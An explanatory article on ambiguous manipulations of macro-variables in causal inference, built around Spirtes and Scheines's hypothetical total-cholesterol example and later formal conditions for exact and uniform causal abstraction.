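# Ambiguous manipulations of macro-variables and goals stated over them

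## What it means to intervene on a coarse variable

A manipulation of a system is ambiguous when its description does not specify exactly what is done. This happens when someone sets a coarse quantity to a value that many different finer-level changes would produce, and those changes do not all have the same effects. The problem belongs to causal inference, the part of statistics and philosophy concerned with using data to make reliable claims about the effects of actions. The philosophers Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines named the problem in their 2004 paper *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, and most later writers have kept their example.

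Blood carries cholesterol in two main forms, low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL). Spirtes and Scheines stipulate that LDL causes heart disease, that HDL prevents it, and that total cholesterol is the sum of the two. Two diets can then bring total cholesterol to the same medium level, one with high LDL and low HDL and the other with low LDL and high HDL. The first diet raises the risk of heart disease above the rate in the population, and the second lowers it. So a medium level of total cholesterol seems to have no single effect on the heart.

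LDL and HDL are the micro-variables here, the variables of the finer description. Total cholesterol is a macro-variable because the values of LDL and HDL determine its value. Different combinations of LDL and HDL can produce the same total. For example, LDL at 120 milligrams per decilitre and HDL at 60 give a total of 180, as do LDL at 140 and HDL at 40. Each such combination is a realization of the value 180. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) gives an example from neuroscience, where the exact firing times of all the neurons determine whether a 30-hertz rhythm is present, but the presence of the rhythm need not determine the firing times.

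Economists face the same ambiguity with years of schooling. *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (2025) points out that two people with twelve years each may have had radically different educations. In principle, the estimated effect of schooling can be negative even though every kind of schooling does some good. This could happen if people with thirteen years had more of a nearly useless kind, and less of a very useful kind, than people with twelve.

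A causal graph is a diagram of such a system, with a point for each variable and an arrow from A to B when A is a direct cause of B. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, defines the arrow to mean that two manipulations that differ only in the value they give A can lead to different values of B. In the cholesterol example, one arrow runs from LDL to heart disease and another from HDL. Spirtes and Scheines then add total cholesterol and connect LDL and HDL to it with bold arrows, which represent definition, not causation.

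An intervention, written do(X = x), sets X to x from outside, so that X no longer depends on its usual causes. On the graph, this deletes the arrows that point into X. Setting a variable is different from observing it. Learning that a patient has heart disease is some evidence that her LDL is high. If someone gave her heart disease by outside means, her LDL would stay the same, and the disease would be no evidence about it.

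### The assumption that the method does not matter

Accounts of intervention differ in detail, but Spirtes and Scheines find that they all share the assumption that when someone ideally and directly sets exactly one variable, how they set it makes no difference to how the rest of the system responds. This is why the expression do(X = x) can give a value without specifying how it is set. Spirtes builds the assumption into the model's equations, so an equation that gives heart disease as a function of LDL must hold whether the patient's own metabolism or an experimenter set the LDL level.

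Statisticians have their own version of this requirement, which Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026) trace to Donald Rubin in *Lost in Aggregation*. In 1986, Rubin required that a person's outcome under a treatment be the same "no matter what mechanism is used to assign" it. Tyler VanderWeele later isolated this requirement and called it treatment variation irrelevance. He was thinking of different ways of carrying out one treatment, such as different ways of performing an operation. Tsao and colleagues point out that the requirement also applies to any quantity made up of parts.

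The assumption is a reasonable starting point for LDL, although LDL may itself turn out to be a macro-variable relative to some finer description, in which case the same question arises for it. The assumption is problematic from the start for total cholesterol, because total cholesterol is by definition the sum of LDL and HDL. No experiment can raise it while leaving both unchanged, and every way of setting it is a way of setting them. Spirtes makes a related point about time. In his models a cause always precedes its effect, but a sum and its parts have their values at the same moment, so the sum redescribes the parts and is not caused by them.

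"Set total cholesterol to 180" is therefore an incomplete instruction. According to Tsao and colleagues, it doesn't specify the values of the parts, or the probabilities of their possible values. It also doesn't specify whether the intervention cuts the parts off from their own causes or merely makes sure that they add up to 180. An investigator who studied people whose cholesterol happened to be 180 would be sampling people, not intervening on them, and could mistake confounding for an effect. Confounding occurs when a common cause lies behind both the supposed cause and the outcome. Tsao and colleagues conclude that any causal claim about an aggregate presupposes a distribution over its components, which people generally leave unstated.

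There isn't always one obvious way to set a macro-variable, as an example from Spirtes shows. Two unconnected switches, A and B, can each be at 0 or 1, and C is 0 when they agree and 1 when they differ. If both switches are at 0, C can be set to 1 by flipping either switch and leaving the other alone. The choice matters if a lamp is wired to A, because only flipping A lights it. But C depends on A and B symmetrically, so nothing about C favours flipping one over the other.

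Opinions differ on how common this ambiguity is. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) argues that, for many of the macro-variables people talk about in real life, the effect of an intervention depends so heavily on how someone carries it out that it is hard to find any valid condition, however weak, under which the differences disappear. Spirtes and Scheines allow that all the realizations of a value may have the same effect on some outcome, in which case they call the effect determinate.

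The words "on some outcome" matter because the same manipulation can have a determinate effect on one outcome and an ambiguous effect on another. Suppose, contrary to the original example, that the risk of heart disease depended on LDL and HDL only through their sum. Every realization of a medium total would then carry the same risk of heart disease. But Spirtes and Scheines's model also includes a disease that HDL alone causes, and the risk of that disease would still differ between realizations. The philosopher Zili Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, concludes that total cholesterol's failure as a cause of heart disease is no reason to drop it from studies of other outcomes, and that its success in some other study would not justify using it in general.

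### Why a perfect trial leaves the ambiguity in place

Dong's version of the example is a clinical trial in which diet keeps total cholesterol high in one group of patients and at a medium level in the other. The patients with the medium level turn out to be 20% less likely to develop heart disease. Dong denies that this result has a causal interpretation in terms of total cholesterol, even assuming that the trial is free of confounding and random error.

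Randomization does not help because it makes the two groups alike, on average, only in what precedes the diet, such as age, genes and habits. It cannot balance the changes in LDL and HDL that the diet then causes. The trial therefore measures the effect of the particular mixture of changes that this diet produces. Enrolling ten times as many patients would measure the same effect more precisely. A second trial might reach the same total cholesterol levels through a different mixture and find the opposite result. Spirtes and Scheines stress that nothing in a trial of total cholesterol would indicate that its result depended on how the experimenters changed total cholesterol, and they think it quite plausible that the experimenters would not know either.

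*Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding* (Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with no hidden variables. A shop sells two products, and its revenue is the sum of each product's sales times its price. The sales of the two products are independent, and no common cause links sales to revenue. If the prices are 2 and 10 euros, selling 100 more items raises revenue by 200 euros when all the extra sales are of the cheaper product, by 1,000 euros when they are all of the more expensive one, and by something in between for a mixture. The effect would be unambiguous only if the prices were equal.

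Zhu and colleagues' shop is a linear Gaussian model, in which effects are proportional to their causes and the variables follow bell curves. The problem arises there in a very simple form, which also counts against Spirtes's passing remark that it does not seem to arise in such models.

### Why studies of one variable disagree

In practice, the first sign of an ambiguous manipulation may be that studies of the same variable give different results. Dong imagines researchers in the 1950s who do not know that total cholesterol has components and who find that their studies of it conflict. They would have good reason to suspect the variable, but conflicting results can have other causes, which call for different remedies.

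Dong starts from James Woodward's definition of an ideal intervention in *Making Things Happen* (2003). An ideal intervention on X with respect to an outcome Y makes X independent of its other causes, affects Y only through X, and is statistically independent of anything else that causes Y by a route that does not go through X. The intervention has to be conceivable, but nobody has to be able to carry it out. The effect of X on Y is then the difference in Y, or in the probabilities of its values, between ideal interventions that set X to different values.

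Sometimes the problem is the method of setting X. A diet that lowers total cholesterol may also cut salt, and so protect the heart by lowering blood pressure. Dong calls this kind of side-path intervention "ham-handed", and it violates Woodward's second condition. A method has this problem if it would still change the outcome when X and its parts were held fixed. X may still have a definite effect, which investigators can sometimes recover by measuring the side effect separately and subtracting it, or by adjusting for a variable on the side path. Dong's example is obesity, which exercise and dieting may reduce equally while affecting mortality differently.

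The test has to mention the parts because otherwise it would count every intervention on a macro-variable as a side-path intervention. For example, a diet changes total cholesterol by changing LDL, and LDL acts on the heart. On a graph that contains all of these variables, the route from diet to LDL to heart disease seems to bypass total cholesterol. Dong therefore exempts the route through the realization. The exemption comes from Woodward, whose *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011) defends a framework for causal relationships among variables connected in this way.

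Even with a clean method, results may vary with the person or the setting. A drug may relieve one patient's headache and do nothing for another's. To test for this, one keeps the realization fixed, changes only the person or the context, and checks whether the effect changes. In an extreme case, X helps half of a population and harms the other half, so the average effect is zero even though X affects everyone. Dong counts this as a second kind of heterogeneity and notes that it is what scientists usually mean by "heterogeneous effects". It is better kept separate from differences between realizations because it is addressed differently, by comparing people or settings that are alike in the relevant respects. Dong does not think such variation disqualifies a variable, since nearly every high-level cause shows some of it.

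The line between a variable's background and its realizations is not always sharp, though. In one of Dong's examples, two habitats can have the same level of biodiversity but differ in stability because their species interact differently. Dong treats the interactions as part of the background. Someone who thines that a level of biodiversity is realized by particular species, with their particular ways of interacting, could as easily say that the two habitats differ in their realizations.

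A different problem arises when people disagree about what X consists of. Suppose X consists of A, B and C on one plausible understanding, but only A and B on another. An ideal intervention on X will change C on the first understanding but not on the second, so if C affects the outcome, "the effect of X" can mean two different effects. X has this problem if people who agreed about all the measurements would still disagree about which variables make it up. Dong's main example is race. Evidence can bear on such disputes, but they are mainly about what X is, and more data will probably not end them.

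Total cholesterol is ambiguous because it is heterogeneous with respect to heart disease. The test for heterogeneity is whether replacing one realization of a value with another significantly changes the probability of the outcome when the person, setting and definition stay the same and the intervention is ideal. This ambiguity does not depend on salt or on differences between patients, and the formula for total cholesterol is not in dispute.

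When it does, the standard way to remove a misleading association, which is to hold a third variable constant, does not help. If an investigator holds HDL constant and changes total cholesterol, only LDL can change, so the study becomes a study of LDL. The remedy is to replace total cholesterol with LDL and HDL as separate causes. Dong does not conclude that the finest description is always best, because coarse variables are easier to measure, keep models simple, and can bring out patterns that hold across many cases. A variable whose realizations differ only a little may therefore be worth keeping. Dong sets no threshold for how much difference is too much, because that depends on the purpose of the study.

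## The total-cholesterol model with numbers

Spirtes and Scheines put numbers on the cholesterol case in what they call a hypothetical example. HDL and LDL are each either low or high. Total cholesterol is low when both are low, high when both are high, and medium when only one is high. HDL is high in 20% of the population and LDL in 40%, and the two levels are statistically independent. HDL causes one unnamed disease, Disease 1, and LDL causes another, Disease 2.

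There are four combinations of HDL and LDL. Multiplying the probabilities gives each combination's share of the population. For example, people with high LDL and low HDL make up 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 of the population. The last three columns of the table give the risk of each disease.

| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of population | Heart disease | Disease 1 | Disease 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.48 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
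| High | Low | Medium | 0.12 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.32 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Low and high totals each have only one realization, so setting everyone's total to low gives a heart disease risk of 0.4, and setting it to high gives 0.3. A medium total has two realizations. The risk is 0.1 with high HDL and low LDL, and 0.8 with low HDL and high LDL. Moving someone from a low total to a medium one could therefore cut their risk to a quarter or double it.

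### Why the observed rates do not settle the question

A researcher might hope to choose between 0.1 and 0.8 by looking at the population. The overall rate of heart disease is the average of the four risks, weighted by the four shares:

0.48 × 0.4 + 0.12 × 0.1 + 0.32 × 0.8 + 0.08 × 0.3 = 0.484

The baseline rate, when nobody intervenes, is 0.484. An intervention that raises it does harm on average, and one that lowers it does good. But about 45% of the cases included in this rate occur in people whose totals are low or high, so it doesn't even describe people with medium totals.

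The rate among people with medium totals is the right prediction for a stranger when we know only that her total is medium, but it doesn't predict what would happen if someone changed her total to medium. These people make up 0.44 of the population, and their rate is (0.12 × 0.1 + 0.32 × 0.8) / 0.44, or about 0.61. Nobody in the model has a risk of 0.61. The figure is an average of 0.1 and 0.8, and it is closer to 0.8 because high LDL is more common than high HDL. If HDL were high in 40% of people and LDL in 20%, the observed rate would be about 0.29, even though each kind of cholesterol would have the same effect on the heart as before.

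Nothing in the model causes both cholesterol and heart disease, so the problem is not confounding. The observed rate of 0.61 would correctly predict the result of an intervention that produced the two realizations in the same proportions as in the population, but the instruction to set the total to medium does not specify any proportions.

Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023), in *Causal Models with Constraints*, developed a notation for stating what the instruction leaves out. They treat the sum as a constraint that always holds and let the modeller "disconnect" some parts from their usual causes. A disconnected part takes whatever value the constraint requires, while the other parts keep the values they would have had anyway. If only LDL is disconnected, for example, LDL changes by the same amount as the total.

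Suppose, using Spirtes and Scheines's figures, that an intervention gives everyone a medium total by adjusting only LDL. The 80% of people with low HDL end up with high LDL and a risk of 0.8, and the 20% with high HDL end up with low LDL and a risk of 0.1, for an average risk of 0.66. If the intervention adjusts only HDL instead, the 40% with high LDL have a risk of 0.8 and the 60% with low LDL have a risk of 0.1, for an average of 0.38. Adjusting LDL therefore raises the average risk above the baseline of 0.484, and adjusting HDL lowers it, although everyone's total is medium in both cases.

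### Possible answers to an ambiguous question

Spirtes and Scheines consider several ways to describe how setting total cholesterol to medium affects heart disease. They think the most informative description available without further information is the whole range of effects, which here is a risk of either 0.1 or 0.8. The semantics of Beckers and colleagues gives the same result. When every part is disconnected, the model has many solutions, and a claim about the intervention is true only if it holds in all of them. So neither "the risk is 0.1" nor "the risk is 0.8" is true, but "the risk is 0.1 or 0.8" is.

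The range contains only two values because Spirtes and Scheines require that variables manipulated together be independent of each other afterwards. If everyone has a medium total, but some people have high HDL and low LDL and others have the reverse, then HDL and LDL are perfectly negatively correlated. This requirement therefore allows only interventions that give everyone the same realization. A real health programme could easily give different people different diets, and its average result could then fall anywhere between 0.1 and 0.8.

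Another possible answer uses a prior, the probabilities the researcher assigns to the realizations before seeing the result. If the high-LDL realization has probability q, the predicted risk is 0.1 + 0.7q. Equal probabilities give 0.45, slightly below the baseline. The prediction changes from benefit to harm when q passes about 0.55, so two researchers with slightly different priors could give opposite advice. Choosing a prior is a separate problem.

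A researcher can also answer "can't tell". This is safe, but it discards the model's result that the risk will not fall below 0.1 or rise above 0.8.

Spirtes and Scheines call it misleading to answer with a single number from the range, such as 0.1, without indicating that other numbers were possible. They point out that a randomized trial of total cholesterol gives this kind of answer. Suppose 1,000 people in a trial follow a diet that gives them high HDL and low LDL. About 100 of them develop heart disease, compared with about 484 without the diet. In another trial, 1,000 people follow a diet that gives them low HDL and high LDL, and about 800 develop it. Each trial would have a margin of error of two or three percentage points, which accounts for chance in who falls ill but not for the 70-point difference between the diets.

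Someone who believed the result of 0.1 might dismiss the other trial by saying that its diet was not a proper intervention on total cholesterol. In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) examine this kind of dispute. They prove that if a model's own definition of an intervention decides which real actions count as interventions, no experiment can refute a model that fits the observational data. To make a testable prediction, researchers have to decide in advance which actions count. For total cholesterol, that means specifying the diet, or what it must do to LDL and HDL.

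### When only the total matters

Spirtes and Scheines then change only the heart disease figures. The risk is now 0.1 when total cholesterol is low, 0.3 when it is medium, and 0.8 when it is high. A person with a medium total has the same risk whichever kind of cholesterol is high. HDL is no longer protective, and raising it increases the risk by exactly as much as raising LDL does.

Setting the total to medium now gives a risk of 0.3 whichever combination of HDL and LDL produces it, so the effect on heart disease is determinate. The observed rate among people with medium totals is also 0.3, and it would stay at 0.3 if high HDL became more common. A researcher who knew nothing about HDL and LDL could learn the effect of the intervention from the observed rate.

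The effect on Disease 1 is still ambiguous, because that disease depends on HDL alone. Among 1,000 people with medium totals, about 300 would develop heart disease whether the intervention had given them high HDL or high LDL. About 900 would develop Disease 1 with high HDL, and about 200 with high LDL. Researchers who measured only heart disease could correctly report that the method of intervention made no difference to it, and miss a difference of about 700 cases of Disease 1.

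### The faithfulness assumption

The methods Spirtes and Scheines discuss for inferring causes from population data alone rest on two assumptions. The causal Markov assumption is that once we know a variable's direct causes, only its effects can give us more information about it. This holds when the model includes every common cause of its variables. The causal faithfulness assumption is roughly the converse, that the data contain no independences except those the causal graph implies.

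Spirtes illustrates faithfulness with a case of cancellation. Suppose A raises B, B raises C, and A also lowers C directly by exactly as much as it raises C through B. A and C will then be unrelated in the data, although A affects C by two routes. Faithfulness excludes such a coincidence. Without it, a researcher whose data fitted the chain from A to B to C could never rule out an extra arrow from A to C whose effect happened to cancel. The usual defence is that exact cancellation would have probability zero if the strengths of the effects were drawn at random from a continuous range.

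The same reasoning counts against determinate effects. The graph has arrows from both HDL and LDL to heart disease, so it does not imply that they become irrelevant to heart disease once we know the total. But they do become irrelevant when only the total matters. Among people with medium totals, the risk is 0.3 whichever kind is high. If the two risks were 0.30 and 0.31, this independence would disappear. A researcher who accepts this graph and assumes faithfulness therefore excludes the equality as a coincidence, which rules out a determinate effect on heart disease before looking at any data. Spirtes and Scheines respond by weakening the assumption to permit this particular kind of equality.

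The exception is reasonable because such equalities need not be coincidences. *Factored space models* (2024) gives the example of a variable Y that is the mean of several others, and a variable Z that depends on Y and random noise. If we know the mean, we learn nothing more about Z from the individual values, and if we know the individual values, we learn nothing more about Z from the mean. No causal graph implies exactly these independencies. They follow from the definition of a mean and Z's dependence on it, not from effects that happen to cancel.

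*Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) extends this doubt beyond variables connected by a formula. It argues that variables in real data often have no well-defined interventions, which makes it questionable to rely on exact independencies to find causes.

### What population data can reveal

To see how much less a researcher can conclude when manipulations may be ambiguous, Spirtes and Scheines imagine one who measures total cholesterol, heart disease and both numbered diseases, but not HDL or LDL. The sample is as large as necessary, and there may be hidden common causes. For each pair of variables, they ask what the researcher can reliably conclude about the effect of manipulating one on the other. The table combines their results. "None" means that the researcher can conclude there is no effect.

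| Effect of manipulating | HDL protects, assuming no ambiguity | HDL protects, allowing ambiguity | Only the total matters, assuming no ambiguity | Only the total matters, allowing ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease 1 on Disease 2, or the reverse | None | None | None | None |
| Total on Disease 1 or Disease 2 | None | Can't tell | None | Can't tell |
| Heart disease on Disease 1 or Disease 2 | None | Can't tell | None | None |
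| Total on heart disease | Can't tell | Can't tell | Observed risk at that total | Observed risk at that total |
| Heart disease on total | Can't tell | Can't tell | None | None |
| Disease 1 or Disease 2 on total or heart disease | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can't tell |

The most important change is in the effect of total cholesterol on Disease 1. If the researcher assumes that manipulating the total is unambiguous, he concludes that the total has no effect on the disease. This is false, because raising someone's total from low to medium through HDL raises that person's risk of Disease 1 from 0.2 to 0.9.

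The mistake comes from otherwise sound reasoning. Disease 1 and Disease 2 are unrelated, but each is associated with the total. If the total caused Disease 1, whatever connected the total to Disease 2 would also connect the two diseases. Since they are unrelated, the researcher infers that the total causes neither. Each disease might instead affect the total or share a hidden common cause with it, and the data do not show which. The conclusion that the total causes neither disease would be correct if someone could change the total without changing HDL or LDL, but that is impossible because the total is their sum. A researcher who allows for ambiguity would answer "can't tell" instead of reaching this false conclusion.

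The number of pairs with a definite answer falls from six out of twelve to two when HDL protects the heart, and from eight to six when only total cholesterol matters. The remaining six include the effect of total cholesterol on heart disease.

That effect survives because the data have the pattern of a Y structure, in which A and B both cause C, and C causes D. *A theoretical study of Y structures for causal discovery* (Mani, Spirtes and Cooper, 2012) shows that finding this pattern in enough data is sufficient to establish some causal relations, even when there may be hidden common causes. Here the two numbered diseases take the places of A and B, the total takes the place of C, and heart disease takes the place of D. The numbered diseases do not cause the total, but they are signs of HDL and LDL, and the data have the same pattern of independencies. In particular, neither numbered disease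 helps predict heart disease once the total is known.

When HDL protects, the pattern breaks down. Among people with medium totals, those with Disease 1 have a heart disease risk of about 0.36, and those without it have a risk of about 0.77. Disease 1 is a sign of high HDL, which protects the heart, but the disease itself has no protective effect. A researcher who noticed this difference in risk would have reason to suspect that medium totals are not all alike, although a hidden common cause of the two diseases could also explain it.

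A trial can remove even this clue, leaving it only in the population data. If a diet gives everyone low HDL and high LDL, the risk of heart disease is 0.8 both for people with Disease 1 and for people without it.

Spirtes and Scheines do not claim to have a general method. Existing algorithms remain correct for both of their examples if researchers interpret the output a little more cautiously. But if Disease 1 and Disease 2 are associated, and become independent only once we know some third measured variable, no simple reinterpretation gives answers that are both informative and reliable. In every such case they examined, the problem could be detected from the data, so the algorithm could check for it and return "can't tell". They had no proof that it could always be detected.

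### Unequal effects are enough

Later writers often present the example as something that actually happened. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) describes real diet experiments that reached opposite conclusions about total cholesterol, and attributes the conflict to the opposite effects of LDL and HDL. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) still uses a version in which HDL is protective, and calls the example commonly cited. The ambiguity does not depend on whether HDL really protects the heart, which is a question for drug trials.

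Suppose HDL has no effect on the heart, and the risk is 0.4 when LDL is low and 0.8 when it is high. A person with a medium total then has a risk of 0.4 if her HDL is high and 0.8 if her LDL is high. The population rate in this version is 0.56, so setting everyone's total to medium still lowers the rate if it is done through high HDL and still raises it if it is done through high LDL. For a person who starts with a low total, reaching medium through HDL leaves her risk at 0.4, while reaching it through LDL doubles her risk.

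If both kinds of cholesterol were harmful, the size of the effect would still depend on which one was raised. If high HDL alone gave a risk of 0.5 and high LDL alone gave 0.8, raising a low total to medium would always do harm, but it would increase the risk by 0.1 through HDL and by 0.4 through LDL.

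## Mathematical conditions under which the realization does not matter

Checking for a determinate effect in the cholesterol example only requires comparing two risks, but a system with thousands of micro-variables and several macro-variables needs a general test. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, by Paul Rubenstein and colleagues, gives one, which later writers have made stricter.

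The test compares a micro-model and a macro-model of the same system. An abstraction map, written τ, takes each micro-state to the macro-state it realizes. For example, it takes high HDL with low LDL to a medium total. A second map, ω, takes each allowed intervention on the micro-variables to an intervention on the macro-variables. Let P(i) be the probability distribution of the micro-variables after intervention i, and let Q(k) be the distribution that the macro-model gives after intervention k. The macro-model is an exact transformation of the micro-model if, for every allowed i,

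τ(P(i)) = Q(ω(i))

The left side is the result of intervening in the micro-model and then describing the outcome in coarse terms. (Applied to a distribution, τ adds up the probabilities of all the micro-states that realize the same macro-state.) The right side is the result of describing the intervention in coarse terms first and then using only the macro-model. If the transformation is exact, the two sides are equal.

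Suppose two micro-interventions, i and j, both correspond to the macro-intervention k. Then τ(P(i)) = Q(k) = τ(P(j)). The macro-model has only one distribution for k, so i and j must have the same effects on the macro-variables, although they may differ in anything the macro-variables leave out.

Total cholesterol fails this test. In Spirtes and Scheines's example, the two ways of giving everyone a medium total lead to heart disease risks of 0.1 and 0.8. ω must map both to do(total = medium), because both fix the total at medium and neither fixes heart disease, which still varies from person to person. That one macro-intervention would then need to have both risks at once. Rubenstein and colleagues suggest that ambiguous manipulations in general arise from using a macro-model that is not an exact transformation.

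The macro-model passes when the risk depends only on total cholesterol, but fails again if the modeller adds Disease 1, which depends on HDL alone.

Rubenstein and colleagues also prove a positive result about averages. When several effects depend linearly on several causes, the average of the causes has a determinate effect on the average of the effects if one unit of any cause adds the same total amount to the effects. For example, one unit of cause A might add 1 to the first effect and 2 to the second, while one unit of cause B adds 3 to the first and nothing to the second. Two extra units, in any mixture of A and B, then raise the effects by 6 in total, or 3 on average, although the first effect alone could rise by anything from 2 to 6. The shop in Zhu and colleagues' example does not meet this condition because its two products have different prices.

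The definition places two further conditions on ω. Every macro-intervention must correspond to at least one micro-intervention, so that the macro-model makes no predictions about actions with no counterpart in the micro-model. And if one micro-intervention extends another, the corresponding macro-interventions must be related in the same way. To see why, suppose a macro-variable is the sum of X and Y, and X is normally 1. Setting Y to 0 makes the sum 1, and then setting X to 0 as well makes it 0. In the micro-model, the second action adds to the first, but in a macro-model that describes these actions as setting the sum to 1 and setting it to 0, the second would have to undo the first.

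### Which interventions are allowed

The equation has to hold for every allowed intervention, so the result depends on which interventions the modeller allows. Rubenstein and colleagues point out that none of their examples would remain exact if more interventions were allowed. For instance, their result about averages allows only interventions that set all the causes, all the effects, or both. Setting only one cause would let the average vary with the others, so it would not correspond to setting the average to any particular value.

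Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, illustrate the point with an election. A campaign can run either, both or neither of two advertisements to influence 99 voters, who fall into three groups of 33. The macro-model replaces the individual votes with a total for each group and records the election result only as which side won. This is an exact transformation as long as the only interventions are on the advertisements. If someone could also make voter 3 vote in favour, it would be unclear which macro-intervention that corresponded to.

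The restriction is reasonable here, because campaigns can run advertisements but cannot cast other people's votes. A similar restriction might seem to remove the ambiguity in total cholesterol. Suppose the only way to give people a medium total is a diet that produces low HDL and high LDL. Each total then has only one allowed realization, so no two allowed interventions conflict.

With Spirtes and Scheines's figures, an exact transformation does exist in this case, provided that the macro-model includes a hidden common cause of total cholesterol and heart disease, which the definition permits. But the macro-model matches the average risk under the diet only by getting the risks of two groups wrong. It has to reproduce both the risk of about 0.61 among people with medium totals in the population without the diet and the risk of 0.8 when everyone follows the diet. In the macro-model, setting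 the total to medium changes nothing for the 44% of people whose total is already medium, so their risk stays at 0.61. The other 56% must therefore have a risk of 0.95 at a medium total to bring the average up to 0.8. In the micro-model, everyone on the diet has a risk of 0.8, so the macro-model underestimates the risk for the first group and overestimates it for the second.

If the only diet produces high HDL and low LDL instead, no macro-model fits. About 27% of the population have both medium total cholesterol and heart disease. In a macro-model, setting these people's total to the level they already have cannot make them healthy, so the model cannot predict a heart disease rate below about 27%, but the diet lowers the rate to 10%.

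### Stricter definitions

Beckers and Halpern argue that exact transformation is "far too broad" as a definition of when one model is a coarser description of another. They construct two unrelated models, each of which is an exact transformation of the other. In each model, one set of background conditions has probability 1, and the only allowed intervention is to do nothing. The abstraction map sends every state of one model to the state that the other is certain to be in, so the equation that defines exact transformation holds almost trivially. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) finds a related problem. A modeller can sometimes swap macro-values that have the same probability and keep the transformation exact, even if the swap makes no causal sense.

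Both cases depend on a convenient choice of probabilities, so Beckers and Halpern define a uniform transformation, which must hold for every probability distribution over the micro-model's background conditions. They prove that this is equivalent to requiring that, for each set of background conditions in the micro-model, some set in the macro-model leads to the same macro-state under every allowed intervention.

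This excludes the macro-model for the high-LDL diet. A healthy woman may have medium total cholesterol because her HDL is high, yet develop heart disease on the diet. To represent her, the macro-model would need background conditions under which her total is medium and she is healthy, but setting her total to medium makes her ill. No such conditions exist, because setting a variable in the model to the value it already has changes nothing.

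A modeller could still choose ω to suit the macro-model, by pairing micro-interventions with macro-interventions in a way that hides important differences between the micro-interventions. In what Beckers and Halpern call an abstraction, the map between states determines the map between interventions. The micro-states compatible with setting HDL to high and LDL to low all have medium total cholesterol, and they include states with and without heart disease, so this intervention corresponds to setting the total to medium. Setting only LDL to high allows both medium and high totals, so it does not correspond to setting the total to any value.

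The modeller could also leave out macro-interventions that cause trouble. A strong abstraction prevents this because, as *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) explains, it must include every possible intervention on the macro-variables. The modeller could not, for example, save the total-cholesterol model by declaring that it makes no predictions about medium totals.

Beckers and Halpern expect a special case, constructive abstraction, to be the most useful in practice. In constructive abstraction, the modeller divides the micro-variables into separate groups and turns each group into one macro-variable, as when HDL and LDL become total cholesterol. Beckers and Halpern warn against replacing three variables with their sum if settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes.

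### The abstract invariance condition

Kevin Xia and Elias Bareinboim give this warning a precise form in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*. Their abstract invariance condition concerns the equations of the micro-model. Let f be those equations, which give each variable's value from its direct causes and the background conditions u. In slightly simplified notation, the condition is:

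if τ(v₁) = τ(v₂), then τ(f(v₁, u)) = τ(f(v₂, u)) for every u

Here v₁ and v₂ are any two micro-states that realize the same macro-state. Applying the equations to each under the same background conditions must give results that agree at the macro level. This must hold for every macro-variable in the model.

Xia and Bareinboim's example involves two insurance companies that sell three plans. Plans 1 and 3 each have a 90% chance of leading to an approved claim, and plan 2 has a 10% chance. An analyst groups plans 1 and 2 as "cheap". The effect of a cheap plan on approval is now ambiguous, because the chance of approval could be 90% or 10%.

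Even merging plans 1 and 3, which have equal approval rates, violates the condition as written. The model gives each plan its own background variable for whether a claim succeeds. If these variables are independent, 18% of customers would have a claim approved under one of the two plans and refused under the other. The condition has to hold for every u, meaning every customer, and equal rates do not guarantee that. *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023) likewise allows several levels of a treatment to be combined into one only if the outcomes agree for each individual.

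No trial can directly confirm that two realizations would have the same effect on each person, because each person receives only one at a time. A large trial can show that two diets lead to the same rate of heart disease, but not that the same people would fall ill on both. A health service can predict the number of cases without knowing this, but a doctor would need to know it to tell whether a particular patient would have stayed healthy on the other diet.

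According to *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, people who use coarse variables generally assume that the condition holds. They can rarely check it, because they seldom know the true equations. Methods that compress data are especially likely to violate the condition, because discarding any detail that matters later is enough to break it.

A violation can also make an analyst see an effect that does not exist. In the insurance model, the company affects approval only through the plan. But the first company's cheap plans are mostly plan 1 and the second company's are mostly plan 2, so the approval rate among customers with cheap plans is 74% at the first company and 26% at the second. An analyst who knew only that these plans were cheap might conclude that the companies handled claims differently. Xia and Bareinboim's solution, projected abstraction, treats "cheap"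 as a probability distribution over the plans.

In philosophy, Woodward calls the corresponding idea conditional irrelevance. Micro-variables are conditionally irrelevant to an outcome, given a macro-variable, if changing them does not change the outcome as long as the macro-variable keeps its value. For example, if the risk of heart disease depends only on the sum of HDL and LDL, both can be causes of heart disease and still be conditionally irrelevant to it given total cholesterol.

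Conditional irrelevance is closer than the abstract invariance condition to the idea of a determinate effect, because it concerns one outcome at a time. Adding Disease 1 to the macro-model would violate the abstract invariance condition, but HDL and LDL would remain conditionally irrelevant to heart disease.

Gases very nearly meet Woodward's condition. For a given amount of gas at a fixed temperature and volume, almost any arrangement of the molecules' motions produces the same pressure, but a few do not, such as one in which all the molecules move in parallel. A condition that allowed no exceptions would therefore exclude even temperature, one of the most successful macro-variables.

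### Measuring the size of a failure

Rubenstein and colleagues propose relaxing the equation so that the two distributions need only be approximately equal, but leave the details to later work. They point out that a slightly inaccurate model with few variables may be preferable to an accurate but complicated one.

A simple measure of the error is the largest difference between the two sides of the equation across all allowed interventions. Suppose a macro-model predicts a heart disease risk of p for a medium total, when the true risk is 0.1 or 0.8 depending on the diet. The largest error is smallest when p is 0.45, where it equals 0.35. No macro-model can do better, because any single prediction must miss at least one of the two risks by at least half the distance between them.

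If the two risks were 0.30 and 0.31, the unavoidable error would be half a percentage point, which hardly anyone would mind. The error is between these extremes when both kinds of cholesterol are harmful, with risks of 0.5 for high HDL alone and 0.8 for high LDL alone. The best prediction is then 0.65, with an error of 0.15. That prediction is too inaccurate to tell a patient with a low total how much her risk will rise, but accurate enough to tell her that it will.

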